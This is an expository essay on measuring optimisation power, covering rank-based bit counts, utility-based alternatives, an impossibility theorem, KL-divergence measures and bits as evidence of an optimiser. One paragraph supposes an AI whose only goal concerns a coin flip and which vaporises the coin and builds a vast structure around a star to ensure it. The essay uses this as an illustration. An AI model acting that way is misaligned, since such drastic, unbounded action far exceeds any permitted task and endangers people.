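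The rank formula measures a mind's power but not its effort, a distinction made by a later commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power*. Power is the mind's effect on the world as seen by an outsider who doesn't know how the mind works. Effort depends on the mind's search method, and the commenter compares it to an algorithm's running time, such as the number of rounds multiplied by the time each round takes.

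The size of the target doesn't show how much effort a task takes either. In the same discussion, Toby compares two tasks that each require an output of 10 million bits. In the first, all the bits must be the same. Only two outputs qualify, all ones and all zeros, so the task requires 9,999,999 bits of optimisation, but a program of a few lines can do it. In the second, the output must be a music file that sounds good. Far more outputs qualify, so the task requires fewer bits of optimisation, although it seems much harder.

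Yudkowsky replies that the task with such a simple pattern is easy only for someone who sees the pattern. A searcher who submits random strings and learns only whether they pass would find it harder than the music file. A comment on Armstrong's post gives another example, comparing the problem of finding the number that must be added to *x* to give *z* with that of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. One can choose cases in which a random guess is equally likely to solve either problem, but a pocket calculator can solve the first, and nobody knows a fast general method for the second.

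Two actions that take the same effort can differ widely in bits. A participant in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Measured against all possible worlds, pressing the first counts for an enormous number of bits and pressing the second for relatively few.

The best reply is to include the buttons in the baseline. If the default is that someone presses one of them at random, the best world has a probability of one half, so choosing it is worth one bit. The taco is the worst available result and scores zero. The participant anticipates this kind of reply by noting that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so under a suitable baseline it would take more bits to get one in the desert. But setting that baseline requires already knowing how hard it is to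 get a taco in each place, which is most of what we wanted to learn from the measure.

Optimisation power also depends on what an agent happens to have and want. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* says that a village idiot who learned the password to an enormous abandoned bank account would have more optimisation power than Einstein. Another describes an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin doesn't land heads on its next flip. It can score at most about one bit, even if it vaporises the coin and builds a vast structure around a star to make sure it succeeded. A low score therefore doesn't show that a system is weak or harmless.

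### Slight gains and vast ones

Armstrong also objects that bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. He writes that an AI is nothing to fear if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better.

Many bits of optimisation may add little value when a problem leaves little room for improvement. Suppose solutions have values between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. Even an extremely capable searcher can gain little more because the problem is easy to solve almost perfectly, and we can't tell how small the gain is from the number of bits alone.

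*Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a measure that uses utilities as well as rank. It argues that the second best of three outcomes should count for more if it is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. But utilities have no natural zero or unit, so two different sets of numbers can describe the same preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit can describe the same temperatures. A good measure must give the same answer for both sets.

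Alex Altair tried to make the idea precise in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012). *Optimisation Measures* adapts his proposal to a single action by dividing the gain in expected utility by the size of the starting value. Going from 10 to 15 then scores 0.5. Adding 90 to every utility doesn't change the preferences, but the same gain, now from 100 to 105, scores only 0.05.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring utility from the worst outcome instead. It takes the expected utility above this minimum under the default, finds the share that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, and takes minus the logarithm of that share. This is the rank formula with shares of expected utility in place of shares of probability.

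Suppose three outcomes are equally likely and have utilities of 10, 9 and 0. The best one provides 10/19 of the total utility, so it scores 0.93 bits, compared with 1.58 when measured by rank. The middle one scores zero, because it and the best together provide all of the utility. It would also score zero if its utility were 1, so the formula fails in the case it was designed to handle.

A second flaw is that the score depends on outcomes that can't happen. If we add an impossible disaster with a utility of minus a million, the best outcome's score rises from 0.93 bits to 1.58, and the middle one's from zero to 0.58. Compared with the disaster, the three real outcomes are almost equally good, so their shares of utility become almost equal to their probabilities. The formula then gives nearly the same scores as the rank formula and loses the information about utility that it was meant to add.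 This contradicts the claim in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* that such an addition can make the score arbitrarily low.

Measuring from the status quo doesn't work either if that means the default's expected utility, because the default's average gain over itself is zero and the formula would divide by it.

A commenter suggests replacing bits with the number of standard deviations by which expected utility has risen above the default. If a panel's utility is its number of correct switches, the default averages 20 with a standard deviation of 3.2. Getting 30 right then scores 3.2, and getting all 40 right scores 6.3. The commenter also suggests using the fraction of the possible gain, which would be a half for 30 switches and one for 40. Changing the zero or the unit of utility affects neither measure.

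### The impossibility result

*Optimisation Measures* states what a utility-based measure should do and proves that little freedom remains. An action replaces the default probabilities of the outcomes with new ones, and the measure gives this change a score. There are six formal conditions:

1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities never make the score jump.
2. Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number doesn't change it.
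3. Adding the same number to all utilities doesn't change it.
4. The score is zero if the action leaves expected utility at its default value.
5. An action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
6. If someone chooses between two actions by a random device, the score of the mixture is the average of their scores, weighted by probability.

A seventh, informal condition is that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". It should lead to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about utility directly.

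The theorem is that a measure meets the six formal conditions if and only if it is the expected value of a rescaled utility function whose average under the default is zero. In the proof, the sixth condition requires an action's score to be the average of scores for single outcomes. The second and third ensure that those scores don't depend on which of the equivalent utility functions we started with. The fifth ensures that averaging them ranks all gambles in the same order as expected utility does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem then implies that the scores are the original utilities multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, which the fourth condition fixes.

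Only the choice of scale remains open. The commenter's standard deviations and fractions of the possible gain are two such choices, and both amount to expected utility in new units. *Optimisation Measures* calls the theorem "moderately strong evidence" that no measure can meet all seven conditions. The conflict with the seventh condition falls short of a proof because the scale may depend on the default and the preferences in some subtle and revealing way.

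The rank formula avoids this result by failing three of the conditions. First, it can give a higher score to an action with lower expected utility. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 4, 3 and 0. An action that always achieves the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits, while one that achieves the best or the worst with equal probability has an expected utility of 2 and scores 0.79 bits. Second, the score jumps when a worse outcome improves until it ties with the one achieved. Third, the score is zero only for an action that always leads to the worst outcome, so an action that changes nothing usually scores above zero.

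It isn't obvious that a measure of optimisation should meet the fourth and fifth conditions. A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* takes maximising income as the goal and compares getting a menial job with robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it. The job pays more, but the robbery may well be harder to pull off. The reply is that we may want to give credit only for useful optimisation. The disagreement is over whether to measure how difficult a result is to achieve or how desirable it is.

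Scott Garrabrant's proposal drops the sixth condition and keeps the other five. It uses KL divergence to measure how much an action disturbs the world. An action's score is the smallest disturbance of the default that would achieve at least the same expected utility, so an action gets no credit for disturbing the world more than necessary. Actions that lower expected utility get negative scores.

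Suppose a switch is equally likely to be right or wrong, and an action makes it right 90% of the time. Garrabrant's measure gives the action 0.74 bits. As the action approaches certain success, its score grows without limit, although the rank formula gives certain success only one bit. The score grows this way because KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first, and *Optimisation Measures* puts the default first. With the default second, 90% reliability scores 0.53 bits and certainty scores exactly one. That version agrees with the rank formula whenever an action guarantees the best outcome.

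Giving up the sixth condition also means that single outcomes no longer have their own scores. *Optimisation Measures* compares this to having Shannon's entropy without the information content of individual messages.

Altair later came to think that optimisation has nothing to do with utility functions. A comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* explains that an agent, unlike other optimisers, needs them because it has to choose between gambles, which a ranking alone can't settle, as with the satellite launch. Natural selection never faces such a choice, because mutations occur and some carriers die. On this view, leaving utilities out of the bit count is a fault only if we want to measure how well an agent gambles or how much it gains.

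### Bits as evidence of an optimiser

*Measuring Optimization Power* says that highly optimised events are strong evidence for the processes that produce them. A commenter objects that this repeats a well-known mistake about p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if nothing unusual is going on. The rank formula uses the same kind of tail probability. To judge whether an optimiser was at work, we need a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the actual result with an optimiser divided by its probability without one.

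In the commenter's example, a result is worth 10 bits, but any optimiser would have achieved at least 100. The result is therefore evidence against an optimiser, even though chance produces one that good only once in 1,024 tries.

If there are no ties, chance produces a result of between 10 and 11 bits once in 2,048 tries. Suppose an optimiser would produce one once in ten tries. Such a result is then about 205 times as likely with an optimiser as without one. But if we had put the probability that an optimiser was present at 1 in 1,000, the result would raise it to only 17%.

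As the commenter notes, the tail probability works if an optimiser is equally likely to achieve any number of bits. For example, suppose its score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 bits. A result between 10 and 11 bits is then about 20 times as likely with an optimiser as without one, and each extra bit doubles the ratio. In this case more bits always mean stronger evidence, though the ratio of 20 is much smaller than the 1,024 that the tail probability implies.

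The number of tries matters too. If a million people each set a panel by coin toss and only the best result makes the news, that result will probably have about 35 switches right, which is worth 20 bits, even though nobody steered the panel.

A high number of bits may also have a simpler explanation than a goal. If heads counts as better, a coin that lands heads 30 times in a row has achieved 30 bits, but Yudkowsky says we can just say that the coin always lands heads, without describing it as wanting heads. He thinks talk of goals is useful when we can predict where a process will end up but not the steps it will take. The same reasoning applies to a commenter's question about whether the principle of least action is infinitely intelligent. The principle describes the paths of moving bodies as those that minimise a certain quantity (strictly, small changes to the path leave it almost unchanged).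 These paths rank very high if a smaller quantity counts as better, but the equations of motion predict every step, so the goal adds nothing to the prediction.

### Choosing the preference ordering afterwards

Every outcome ranks first in some ordering, so a random-looking panel scores 40 bits if we decide, after seeing it, that its exact setting was the goal. Another commenter asks whether a different mind might watch someone flip the switch that saves the world and see only a photon maximiser that hit the switch by accident while giving off waste heat.

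Yudkowsky answers that someone who suspects there is an unknown mind has to use some of the evidence to show that it exists, some to work out what it wants and some to estimate its power. Only the remaining evidence can support the theory, which should ideally predict new events.

If someone tries a definite list of *K* orderings and reports the highest score, they should subtract log<sub>2</sub> *K* bits from it. An unoptimised result has at most a 1 in 2<sup>*b*</sup> chance of scoring at least *b* bits on any given ordering, so the chance that its highest score across *K* orderings reaches *b* bits is at most *K* in 2<sup>*b*</sup>. Trying 1,000 orderings means subtracting about 10 bits. Allowing any of the panel's 1.1 trillion settings to be the goal means subtracting 40 bits, which is the panel's entire score.

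If a second panel had the same setting, no bits would be needed to specify the goal, because the first panel has already fixed it. The 40 bits would be strong evidence that the match wasn't chance, but someone may have copied the first panel without caring whether any switch was right.
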